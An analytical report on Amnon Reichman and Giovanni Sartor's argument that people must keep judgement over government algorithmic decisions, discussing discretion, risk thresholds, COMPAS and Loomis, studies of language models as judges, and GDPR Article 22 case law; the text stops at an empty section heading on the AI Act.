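# Amnon Reichman on constitutional limits to algorithmic decisions by government

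## Who is Amnon Reichman, and which government algorithms does the argument concern?

Amnon Reichman is a professor of constitutional and administrative law at the University of Haifa in Israel who writes on how the state uses computers and AI. Constitutional law sets the state's powers and the rights that limit them, and administrative law governs how ministries and agencies use those powers day to day. According to the University of Haifa, Reichman clerked for Justice Aharon Barak at the Israeli Supreme Court in 1994–95, received a doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2000 and joined the Haifa faculty in 2001. Reichman has also directed the university's Center for Cyber, Law and Policy. Most of Reichman's publications are on other subjects, such as judicial review of the military, hate speech, religious satire, and law and film. A few of the older ones contain ideas that return in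 the later work on machines. A 2005 article treats human dignity as membership in a community of moral agents, and a 2003 essay concerns law, literature and empathy.

Reichman co-wrote his main texts on government algorithms. The fullest is "Algorithms and Regulation" (2021), a chapter with Giovanni Sartor, a professor of legal informatics at Bologna and at the European University Institute in Florence. They accept AI as an aid to government but hold that people must keep the judgement that applying law requires. The chapter appears in *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, which Reichman co-edited with Micklitz, Pollicino and others. *From a Panacea to a Panopticon* (2020), an article with Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban, is a history of Legal-Net, the digital system that Israel's courts use to manage cases. *The User, the Superuser, and the Regulator* (2020), an article with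 Eldar Haber, distinguishes the roles that different state bodies play in digital defence, attack and surveillance.

Reichman has kept working on the subject. The European University Institute's undated profile of Reichman, a visiting fellow there, lists projects on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of a new technology, usually under relaxed rules) and on the "jurisprudential significance of the rise of AI models", whether governments or companies run them. The profile lists no conclusions, so this report relies on the 2021 chapter for the argument.

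In a short opinion in *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026), translated by Afik Law, the Israeli judge Gila Kanfi-Steinitz accepts that AI tools can improve public services and save money. She reads the lead judgment, which concerns the municipality's failures, as a warning about how authorities use these tools.

### The legal vocabulary

Reichman and Sartor use "algorithm" to mean a sequence of instructions so precise that whoever carries it out needs no fresh thought and gets the same result from the same input, though they allow that some computer algorithms add an element of chance. An algorithm in this sense doesn't require a computer. Tax offices and social security agencies worked from detailed rules and calculations long before they had computers, and a clerk who looked up a payment in a benefit table was already executing an algorithm.

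Discretion, the room that a legal norm leaves an official or judge to choose between outcomes, is hard to treat this way. The amount of discretion depends partly on how the norm is drafted. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets precise conditions, while a standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, requires judgement to apply. But Reichman and Sartor think rules leave discretion too, and they draw on two twentieth-century legal theorists to explain why. Hans Kelsen held that a norm only supplies a frame, within which the person applying it must still choose. H. L. A. Hart made the more cautious claim that a rule has a core of clear cases, the ones its makers had in mind, and a grey area around it where someone has to choose between competing interests. Grey-area cases often arise in benefits law. A claimant may be in obvious need but seem to fall outside the wording of a scheme meant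 to relieve need, and the official then has to weigh the scheme's purpose against its text.

Modern public law limits officials' discretion by treating some considerations as irrelevant or illegitimate and requiring officials to give proper weight to the rest. The main test of weight is proportionality. A measure that limits a right must serve its aim, be the least restrictive means of doing so, and not do clearly more harm than good. For example, an agency that wants to read every claimant's bank records to find fraud would have to show that reading them helps, that no less intrusive method would work, and that the loss of privacy does not clearly outweigh the gain. Reichman and Sartor find this test hard to put into code because reliable data are often missing, causes are unclear, and nobody has agreed on the numbers a program would need to determine when one thing clearly outweighs another.

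Due process is the right to a fair procedure, including a real chance to contest a decision. A person loses that chance when the data or the reasons behind the decision are opaque. Separation of powers divides the state's authority among a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out, and courts that settle disputes, each able to check the others. Algorithms can be used in more than one of these functions. Reichman and Sartor write that the state may use them when it acts directly (sending out police patrols, for example), when it administers a scheme by granting licences or collecting taxes, and when it designs the scheme.

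### How a program learns to predict

Until a few decades ago, people who wanted a computer to reason about legal cases had to write down all the knowledge it needed. They built "expert systems", which combined a store of rules with an engine that drew inferences from them. Some worked, mainly in tax and social security. Elsewhere they tended to fall short, because specialists could not express all the relevant knowledge, including common sense, in formal language, and keeping the store up to date took constant and costly effort.

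In machine learning, people supply data and a learning method, and the program builds its own model. In supervised learning, which Reichman and Sartor call the most popular approach, an agency might start with past benefit claims. Each record pairs a description (the claimant's age, earnings, household, earlier late reports) with an answer, such as whether investigators found fraud. The learning algorithm looks for combinations of features that tend to go with each answer and stores those correlations in a model. The model may be a decision tree, a set of rules, or a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between nodes. When a new claim arrives, the model gives it the same answer as the most similar past claims, sometimes with a probability.

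This output is usually called a prediction, which is slightly misleading. Prediction here means inferring a missing fact from known ones, and the missing fact may be about the present. For example, a claim is already honest or fraudulent when it arrives. The "answers" in the training data are also only what somebody recorded, so a model trained on the frauds that investigators found partly reflects where they chose to look.

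Other methods don't need a set of correct answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. It occasionally tries a random action to test whether the result is better, which in government could mean experimenting on people. In unsupervised learning, the program only groups similar items. Reichman and Sartor imagine using it on bail and parole cases, where it might reveal a link between injuries and drugs when officials had expected a link to weapons.

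### Application, discretionary and policy algorithms

Reichman and Sartor classify government algorithms by what they do. An application algorithm applies criteria that people fixed in advance. For example, a program that calculates a tax bill from the figures on a return needs no machine learning. The law must be specific enough to translate into code, and the facts must be reliable. When both conditions are met, the office processes cases faster and treats similar cases more consistently.

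A discretionary algorithm is a learning program that may itself develop the criteria for a decision. In welfare fraud detection, for example, a statute can define fraud but doesn't specify which files an agency should review. A program with enough data may select files using features that legislators never considered, such as the hour at which people file or their postcode. If the model is a neural network, its criteria may not be expressed in words.

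A policy algorithm helps to assess or design a regulatory scheme. A health ministry might use one to estimate which of several measures would do most against a disease, under what conditions and at what cost. Such an algorithm concerns how means relate to ends rather than a single case. In Reichman and Sartor's account, it helps to choose the means, while people still decide the scheme's goals.

The categories can overlap. An inspector can use a model that predicts tax evasion to decide whom to audit, and a minister can use the same model to identify a deduction that invites abuse, so it serves as a discretionary algorithm in one office and a policy algorithm in the other. A traffic camera may use machine learning to read a number plate while the law on speeding stays as the legislature wrote it. Who devised the criteria seems to matter more legally than whether any learning took place. "Discretionary"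 is a slightly awkward label, since a program that finds a useful correlation has not weighed anyone's interests. Reichman and Sartor themselves put machine "discretion" in quotation marks, and wrote in 2021 that no machine could yet assess the relative importance of the values at stake in a legal decision.

### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction does not determine the decision, since a judge could grant or refuse bail to a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of fleeing. Often an official considers the prediction and then decides, as a judge does with an estimate of reoffending. This is called having a human in the loop, while a human over the loop supervises the system and can step in. Reichman and Sartor say that whether to keep a human in the loop is "ultimately a normative choice", and they describe three ways an agency could hand the decision, as well as the prediction, to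 the system.

The simplest is a fixed threshold. Someone writes a rule in advance, such as rejecting any loan application whose chance of default exceeds a certain figure, and the system applies it. An invented example shows how much depends on the figure. An agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a program gives each claim a risk score. The agency can flag every claim above a low score, or only those above a high one.

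| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 | 100 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 100 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 25% | 51% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between the thresholds. The high threshold classifies 98.02 per cent of claims correctly and the low one 94.7 per cent, but an agency that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 60 more frauds and flags 392 more honest people, or about 6.5 for each extra fraud. On these figures, the low threshold makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least six and a half times as bad as flagging an honest claimant. That judgement might be reasonable if a flag leads to a phone call, but it is much harder to defend if a flag stops a family's payments.

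Data about claimants cannot supply that ratio. Reichman and Sartor write that the choice of decision rule "is where the normative work is being done", and they expect people to make that choice. The example also supports their doubts about coding proportionality. The high threshold is the less harmful means, but it catches fewer frauds, so an agency can always reply that it does not achieve the aim equally well. The dispute then moves to the final step, weighing harm against good, where somebody has to set a number or at least defend one.

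An agency may instead have a clear goal but no rule linking predictions to actions, and let the system learn which actions best achieve the goal. The chapter's example is online advertising, where a program learns which messages get the most clicks from which users. Advertising affects the seller's profit, the consumer's interests and overall fairness, but the program blindly pursues a single proxy for all of them, the number of clicks or purchases. A benefits agency that rewarded a program for money recovered would have the same problem. The program could do well by pursuing claimants who made honest mistakes and repay readily, while organised fraud, which is slow and expensive to prove, continued. Here too people made the value judgement, when they chose the proxy, but that choice is easier to overlook than the choice of a threshold because it looks like a technical matter of measurement.

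When even the goals are unclear, a system can still imitate people. It learns from records of people's past decisions, predicts what a person would decide now, and gives that prediction as its answer. Translation programs work this way, as do programs that write documents by predicting how a person would write them. That description also fits the language models that became famous after the chapter came out. In law, this approach is called predictive justice, and the system forecasts or suggests the ruling a judge would give.

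Reichman and Sartor explain why algorithms used in law are especially likely to imitate past decisions. A doctor's diagnosis can be checked against what happens to the patient, but no comparable event shows whether a court was right about the validity of a will or the meaning of a statute. Even apparently hard facts, such as whether a defendant jumped bail, may reflect inequities in the society that produced them. Without an independent measure of correctness, past decisions become the standard, and the system copies officials' failures and biases along with their good sense.

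When a program imitates past decisions, it is also unclear whether its output is a forecast or a suggestion. If it predicts that a parole board will release a prisoner, the prisoner's lawyer can read that as a forecast. To the board it is a suggestion, at least if its members prefer to decide as they have before.

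## Why must people apply the law, and which decisions may be automated?

A parole board that receives a prediction still has to decide what to do with it. Reichman and Sartor argue that people must make this kind of decision. They start from the premise that even a rule leaves some discretion to whoever applies it.

Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose an ambulance drives in to reach a child who has stopped breathing. The wording of the rule forbids this. But when an official considers the ambulance, other norms become relevant, such as the state's duty to protect life, and there may be no further rule to settle which norm prevails. The ban is also presumably meant to keep people in the park safe, and enforcing it here would defeat that purpose, so the official makes an exception. Reichman and Sartor think law always contains this tension between rule and exception.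 It affects even easy cases, because deciding that a case is easy takes some judgement.

In 1908 the American legal theorist Roscoe Pound attacked "mechanical jurisprudence", the automatic application of precedents and concepts, which he thought would make the law rigid. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted courts to weigh the ends of legislation, the means of reaching them and what would be given up. Reichman and Sartor find even this too narrow, because Holmes's judge takes the ends as given and only needs better information about how to reach them. They want the person applying the law to assess the ends critically too. Such a judge is much harder to automate than Holmes's, because learning programs are good at pursuing a fixed goal efficiently.

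They then argue that discretion helps make law worthy of moral respect. An official who asks what a rule means for a particular claimant is partly asking whether the state ought to enforce that meaning against this person. Discretion is therefore "a feature, not a bug". They concede that officials with discretion may be biased or have favourites. But a code without ambiguity would have to cover every circumstance in advance, and they doubt any code can.

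The last step concerns the rule of law. Reichman and Sartor think it protects against whim, arbitrariness and corrupt self-interest, and expresses human agency, which includes empathy. They conclude that moral agents must both make the rules and apply them, and they reject the common contrast between the rule of law and the rule of men when it is taken to exclude people altogether.

This step needs more support than the earlier ones. Showing that law takes judgement doesn't yet show that the judgement must be human.

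### Ability and authority

Reichman and Sartor offer two kinds of support for having people apply the law, the first of which concerns what algorithms are able to do. In 2021 they wrote that even the most advanced predictive systems had only "blind thought". They trace this idea to Leibniz, who described reasoning in words while the object itself is virtually absent from the mind. For instance, a program that predicts the result of an appeal matches patterns of text to outcomes without understanding what the case is about. They also found it hard to conceive of an algorithm that captures the tension between rule and exception, at least with the technology of the time.

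They don't treat this limit as permanent. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they separate fast, effortless thinking from the slow, effortful kind that people need to follow long instructions. The slow kind overloads quickly, which may be why nobody can perceive or create by working through a list of steps, though a fast machine might be able to.

The other claim is about who has the authority to exercise public power over someone else. They would require a human in or over the loop even if a machine passed a "legal Turing Test", so that nobody could tell its work from a competent official's. Such a machine would still make mistakes, and they think the people harmed would have less reason to tolerate its mistakes than an official's. Under collective rules, some people decide and others bear the consequences. On this argument, people can tolerate errors in this arrangement because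 those who decide know what it feels like to suffer from one. Machines lack this experience, so the solidarity is missing even if they make fewer mistakes.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with language models bear on the ability claim. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court either followed precedent or departed from it. Someone who applied only the law would follow precedent and ignore sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o did this, and law students in the same experiment broadly did too. The judges, by contrast, let the defendant's character influence them and followed precedent less.

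Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its output mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

This does not fit neatly with Reichman and Sartor's doubts, because the exceptions they defend come from a rule's purpose, and a war criminal's pleasant character has little to do with the purpose of the law on war crimes. The judges may have shown wisdom, as Posner and Saran suggest, or bias. The sample was also small, with thirty-one judges spread over four versions.

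Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more direct test. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with the just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision, or to consider sympathy for a party, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more so than people. This is fairly good evidence for the doubt about rule and exception. It also means that whoever writes the instruction largely decides whether a model follows the law or does justice.

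People sometimes waive their contractual rights or share the loss when the other party faces real hardship. But GPT-4o almost never shared losses, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research.

Other results favour the machines. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than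 the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average.

That study treats closeness to the average as a minimal test of accuracy. A model can pass this test and still be further than the judges from the right sentence, so the study's suggestion that such a model is nearer to "any plausible ground truth" doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always gives 9 differs from it by only 1. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the judges are off by 3.4 years on average and the program by 4. Consistency is a merit in sentencing, but it doesn't show that the sentences are right.

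On this evidence, "blind thought" seems too sweeping as a prediction of machines' abilities. A system can apply complicated rules more reliably than judges do, whether or not it understands the rules. The narrower doubt about whether machines can weigh a rule against a reason for an exception has held up better so far. Even that may not last, because Katz and Zamir tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

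### If machines wronged fewer people

Reichman and Sartor cite Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and their co-authors among the supporters of automated prediction. These supporters say that programs should be compared with human performance, not perfection. They argue that a biased program still makes decisions fairer if the officials it replaces are more biased, and that an agency can adjust a program more precisely than a workforce. Kahneman adds that simple algorithms often outperform human intuition, even at assessing people.

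Reichman and Sartor partly accept this. They say it is a policy question whether bad data causes algorithms to make more mistakes than bias and other errors cause people to make. But they add that people can recognise past wrongs and work to remedy them, while a program trained on the record might reinforce them. They also make the solidarity argument, but it is unclear how much that argument can justify. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 eligible claimants and a program wrongly refuses 40. Keeping the officials means that 40 more people go without money they are owed, so that those refused are refused by someone capable of empathy. Many of the 80 would probably choose the program. If the error rates were about equal, solidarity could reasonably decide the matter, but Reichman and Sartor do not say how many extra errors it would justify.

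Some human errors are also hard to accept in this spirit. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 finding that favourable parole rulings became steadily rarer during a session and more common again after the judges' meal breaks. The order of the cases may explain part of the pattern. If hunger or tiredness explains the rest, it is not obvious why a prisoner should find the ruling easier to accept because he has been hungry or tired himself.

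On the other hand, *Generative Gap Filling* also finds that people disagree with one another on legal tasks much more than models do, even when the models come from different families and have different settings and prompts. So when one official misreads a statute, a colleague may read it correctly. If every office uses a similar model, they could all make the same mistake, a risk that an average error rate doesn't measure.

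The comparison also assumes that somebody can count the errors. That is feasible when the error is a miscalculated payment, but much harder when the dispute is over what "reasonable care" means. The less clear the right answer is, the weaker the human-baseline objection becomes and the stronger the authority claim. Posner ended up near this position. In a close case, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

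In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq concludes that no general justification for such a right succeeds, and he proposes an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Reichman and Sartor do not discuss Huq, but their account of dignity suggests a reply. They write that a person is a moral agent and deserves a decision by another moral agent. Huq could answer that treating people accurately also respects them.

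Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, defend a more modest position. They argue that giving people adequate reasons respects their agency, so there is a moral objection to relying on a prediction nobody can understand, even when it is accurate. Other considerations, usually efficiency, can outweigh that objection. This position is easier to defend because it doesn't claim that human involvement always takes priority. It is also less demanding, since a program that people could understand would meet the objection, while Reichman and Sartor would still want a person.

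Courts have begun to make the authority claim themselves. A US district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an aid in a Texas election-law case. In an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026), Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource that judgment. This worry about public perception would remain no matter how accurate the software was. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which takes seriously the idea of models judging cases, also allows that "representational or humanistic reasons" might favour keeping human judges.

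### Four conditions for delegation

Reichman and Sartor allow extensive delegation to machines under four conditions: the decision must be a technical application of a clearly defined norm, the matter must be relatively minor, the data in the case must be fairly simple and verifiable, and the person affected must be able to appeal, perhaps to another machine first but ultimately to a human. They add "to date", so the limits could change. Machine learning has a small role here, mostly in establishing facts. The table applies the conditions to three kinds of decision.

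| | Camera speeding fine | Disability benefit | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical use of a clear norm | Yes, the limit is a number | Only in part: payment rates are clear, but judging what a person can do is not technical | No, the board weighs risk against other interests |
| Minor importance | Usually | No | No |
| Simple, verifiable data | Yes, a speed reading and a photograph | Often not, especially if the condition varies from day to day | No, the central fact lies in the future |
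| Appeal that ends with a human | Essential | Essential, but not enough | Essential, but not enough |

Speeding fines may be automated, with some qualifications. Someone may have copied the number plate, or the driver may have been taking an injured passenger to hospital, but a person can consider both on appeal. The importance of a fine also varies. A first fine is a nuisance, but a delivery driver may lose their licence and job after a later one. An agency could send such cases to an official before it issues the penalty.

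A disability benefit may not be automated as a whole, but a computer can still calculate the payment once a person has decided that the claimant qualifies. Even the calculation needs care, as Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, shows with two cases in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025). One is *Johnson*, a 2020 case about Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. To make automation easier, the regulations counted whatever wages a claimant received in each monthly period. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the employer might pay on a different day, so two months' wages could be counted in one period and sharply reduce the benefit. The government defended the rule as a simple basis for millions of automated calculations, but the Court of Appeal held it irrational.

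The rule in *Johnson* was clear and the wage figures were easy to check, but officials had achieved that clarity by leaving out something that mattered. An agency could satisfy the first condition this way for almost any scheme, so the condition needs a further check on whether the simplified rule still serves its purpose. A human in the loop would have helped these claimants only with the power to depart from the regulations.

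The other case is Robodebt, an Australian programme to recover benefit overpayments, which wrongly treated income as if people had earned it evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, or about A$1,940 each on average. Some of the individual debts may have looked minor to an official, but the programme as a whole was not, so the importance of a decision has to depend partly on how many people one mistake can affect.

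Parole fails three of the four conditions, and an appeal can't make up for that. The board may still consider a risk score, but should not let it determine the decision. COMPAS, a program that several US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates why. Critics found that it wrongly predicted reoffending for a larger proportion of black people than of white people. Its supporters replied that similar proportions of the black and white people it predicted would reoffend did so. Both can be true, and choosing which kind of equality matters more is a value judgement. Reichman and Sartor also report an argument for combining such predictions with an analysis of the causes of reoffending that can be changed. If addiction drives a prisoner's risk, for example, the board might arrange treatment instead of just refusing release.

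### A human in or over every loop

Reichman and Sartor conclude that people must be in the loop, or at least over it, whenever the public sector uses AI. Letting a camera system issue fines by itself seems to conflict with this, unless a human over the loop supervises the system as a whole and other people hear the appeals. But appeals protect only the drivers who bring them. If drivers contest 2 per cent of a million fines, no person may ever review the other 980,000, some of which will be wrong. The supervisor would also need to check a sample of the uncontested fines.

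A more basic objection is that human oversight often doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. They may defer to an algorithm's bad advice, or override its good advice for bad reasons. Green also worries that a nominal overseer makes a flawed system look legitimate. This is a particular problem for the solidarity argument, which depends on an official actually deliberating about the claimant's case rather than approving every recommendation.

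Reichman and Sartor identify part of the danger. They describe software that shows officials that, say, 97 per cent of similar cases ended the same way. The figure helps officials find routine files, but if they follow it, each new decision strengthens the pattern, and past practice becomes fixed without anyone having thought it through.

Their remedy is to train officials to notice how scores and profiles influence them, and to match the amount of human involvement to the need for empathy, value judgements and dealing with unforeseen cases. That would mean light supervision for the speeding fine and a real human decision for parole. The matching is sensible, but Green's findings give reason to doubt that training will be enough. If officials rarely disagree with the software, it could be because the software is good or because nobody is checking. An agency could find out by adding files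 with known errors to the queue and counting how many its officials catch.

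## What explanation and remedy is a person owed, and does European law provide them?

When officials miss a program's mistake, the person it harms may be the only one left who can catch it. She can do that only if she knows what went into the decision. Reichman and Sartor point out that neural networks make this difficult, because it is very hard to explain in understandable terms why one produced a particular output. This also makes it harder for the agency to find and repair faults.

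Suppose a computer program refuses a woman housing support because an old record shows her living with a partner who earns a salary. If the refusal gives this reason, she can produce the partner's new lease to show that they no longer live together. Otherwise, she may spend her appeal proving that her own income is low, which nobody disputed.

### Scores, COMPAS and the Loomis case

Reichman and Sartor object to more than the opacity of scores. They define a score as any number, grade or class that sums up what a person is likely to do, such as a probability of reoffending or a label as a bad customer. They think a liberal democracy should leave people free to shape their own lives, and that people lose some dignity when the state uses a score in dealing with them. But they concede that society might be worse off without scores, and they don't propose a ban. They want people to be able to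 understand, challenge and change their scores, and they want more attention paid to where agencies use them.

One of their examples is the UK's 2020 exam grades, which the authorities used an algorithm to generate from past performance because the pandemic prevented exams. Students objected partly because an exam is supposed to measure what the candidate does on the day. This seems to support a narrower complaint than the one about life stories. Ordinary exam grades are scores too, and few people find them degrading. The 2020 grades were harder to accept because a student could do nothing to change them.

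In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a six-year prison sentence that a judge had given Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the developer treated its formula as a trade secret. The court found no violation of due process because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and the judge could decide how much weight to give them. But the court ruled that scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the scores, including a warning about doubts over their racial fairness.

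Those doubts became widely known the same year, when Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

Such a gap can arise even if a high score is equally reliable for both groups, as COMPAS's supporters replied. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. In each group, the program flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10 per cent. Even a good explanation of his own file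 wouldn't show a defendant this difference, because it appears only across many cases.

Reichman and Sartor see a due-process problem, though they do not say that the court decided *Loomis* wrongly. Defendants face "considerable hurdles" in finding out what a score is based on, and the company's intellectual property rights can keep the code from them. The court's answer also depends on a judge being able to weigh a score without knowing how the program calculated it. If the score already reflects a defendant's earlier convictions and the judge then cites them as a separate reason for a long sentence, they count twice. Without the formula, neither the judge nor the defendant can tell how much the convictions affected the score.

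### Which kind of explanation

Researchers in explainable AI try to give people usable accounts of what learning programs do. Reichman and Sartor set out several choices these researchers face, mostly without settling them. One is between everyday explanations, which are easy to follow but leave out detail, and scientific ones, which reflect the computation better but mean little to most people. Everyday explanations are also open to manipulation, because they usually compare one case with another, and whoever picks the comparison can influence which factor looks decisive.

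An explanation may describe the process that produced the decision, or somebody may construct it afterwards from factors that fit the result. The second kind is easier to produce for a neural network, but it can misdirect an appeal. If a program relied on a claimant's postcode but the later explanation mentions her income, she could disprove the claim about her income without challenging the real reason for the decision.

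Finally, an explanation may cover the whole model or only a single decision. A claimant preparing an appeal mostly needs an explanation of the decision. But the COMPAS dispute shows that someone, perhaps a court or an auditor, also needs information about the whole model.

Reichman and Sartor report arguments by others that more disclosure isn't always better, and they think these are worth keeping in mind. According to these arguments, a person who receives every minor calculation understands less, disclosure can expose other people's private data, and forcing developers to reveal their methods weakens the incentive to invent.

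They also report the reply that humans are opaque too, since nobody fully knows what an official was thinking. They answer that this is a reason to require explanations. An official who knows she will have to justify a decision pays more attention to whether it fits grounds she can state. This answer doesn't directly apply to a program, which calculates the same output whether or not anyone will ask for reasons. A duty to explain can only influence the people who design, buy and approve the program, so it has to apply to them before the agency starts using the program.

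### Legal reasons for refusing a benefit

Reichman and Sartor also report an argument, from a different chapter of the same book, that agencies owe people a legal explanation more than a causal or scientific one. They add, apparently as their own view, that administrative and judicial decisions need grounds that the law accepts and that come from legal sources.

*Case 1* (2026), by Zußner and Wang with lawyers from other legal systems, describes a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The platform shows that she is not eligible, gives no reason and blocks her from resubmitting the form. When she asks the responsible office, it says the platform's response amounts to a formal refusal.

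Suppose the scheme covers restaurants whose turnover fell by at least 30 per cent. The agency could tell her that the application scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.5, which may be true but would not help her. To give a legal explanation, the agency would cite the provision that sets the 30 per cent condition, state that her tax returns show a fall of 24 per cent, and explain why no exception applies. She could then dispute the figure, the agency's reading of "turnover", or the lawfulness of the condition.

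If the program had refused her because restaurants in her area often make false claims, the agency would struggle to write this explanation honestly, since no provision makes her location a ground for refusal. But it could still write a plausible explanation unrelated to the program's output. So a legal explanation protects her only if the stated ground is the one that produced the refusal.

Reichman and Sartor want the state to keep stating its norms in human language for a related reason. They fear that the state could stop relying on norms and instead arrange for people to behave as it wishes, for example by disabling a car remotely or by using targeted rewards for purposes it never discloses. They also fear that AI systems could tell citizens what to do in each situation without showing them the rules behind the instructions. Reichman and Sartor compare such citizens to a driver who follows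 a GPS device turn by turn without a map. In both cases, people would lose some of their control over the rules they live under and some of their ability to criticise them. Reichman and Sartor conclude that people's interpretation of norms written in human language must remain the standard for judging how AI systems apply the law.

### Article 22 and the Court of Justice

On European law, Reichman and Sartor mainly discuss Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. This report adds the wider comparison with European law, much of which is newer than their chapter.

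Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Reichman and Sartor read the last exception as requiring legal authority for automated decisions by the state. That is a fair reading, but Article 22 also allows these decisions with a person's explicit consent, so it requires less than their argument would suggest. They point out that people usually don't know what their data is worth and can't get the service without handing it over. The GDPR's preamble also casts doubt on whether consent to a public authority is usually free.

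The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a larger gap. Reichman and Sartor demand human involvement in every public use of AI, but Article 22 stops applying once an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, and it is often hard to tell whether the official has.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. A benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a program's recommendation may therefore fall under Article 22, though *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies.

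*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned the explanation owed to a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to data about themselves and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually been used to turn the personal data into the result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome. The Court thus chose one of the kinds of explanation that Reichman and Sartor describe, an account in everyday terms of the actual process in the individual case.

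The judgment also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests. The Wisconsin court did not require even this of COMPAS's developer. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, finds that private developers' interests still generally prevail in the United States, while Italian courts treat commercial confidentiality as secondary.

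Yet the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not cover the legal basis for a decision. The restaurant owner might learn from it that she would have received the bonus if her turnover had fallen by another six percentage points, but not which provision makes turnover relevant. To learn that, she has to rely on the duty to give reasons, which comes from administrative law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on the Union's own institutions, along with a duty to hear people before taking a measure that would adversely affect them.

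The EU Court of Justice has sometimes required human review earlier than Reichman and Sartor do. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about automated analysis of communications data for national security, it held that a person must re-examine the result before authorities act against anyone. Reichman and Sartor's conditions for delegation allow some minor decisions to take effect without human review unless someone appeals.

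The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, had a draft that appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position in October and is heading into negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies as of early December 2026.

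The dispute also concerns access rights. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a study in which a trade union institute argues that the proposal would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights, so a weaker right of access could make it harder to get the evidence needed to contest a decision.

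### The AI Act in December 2026

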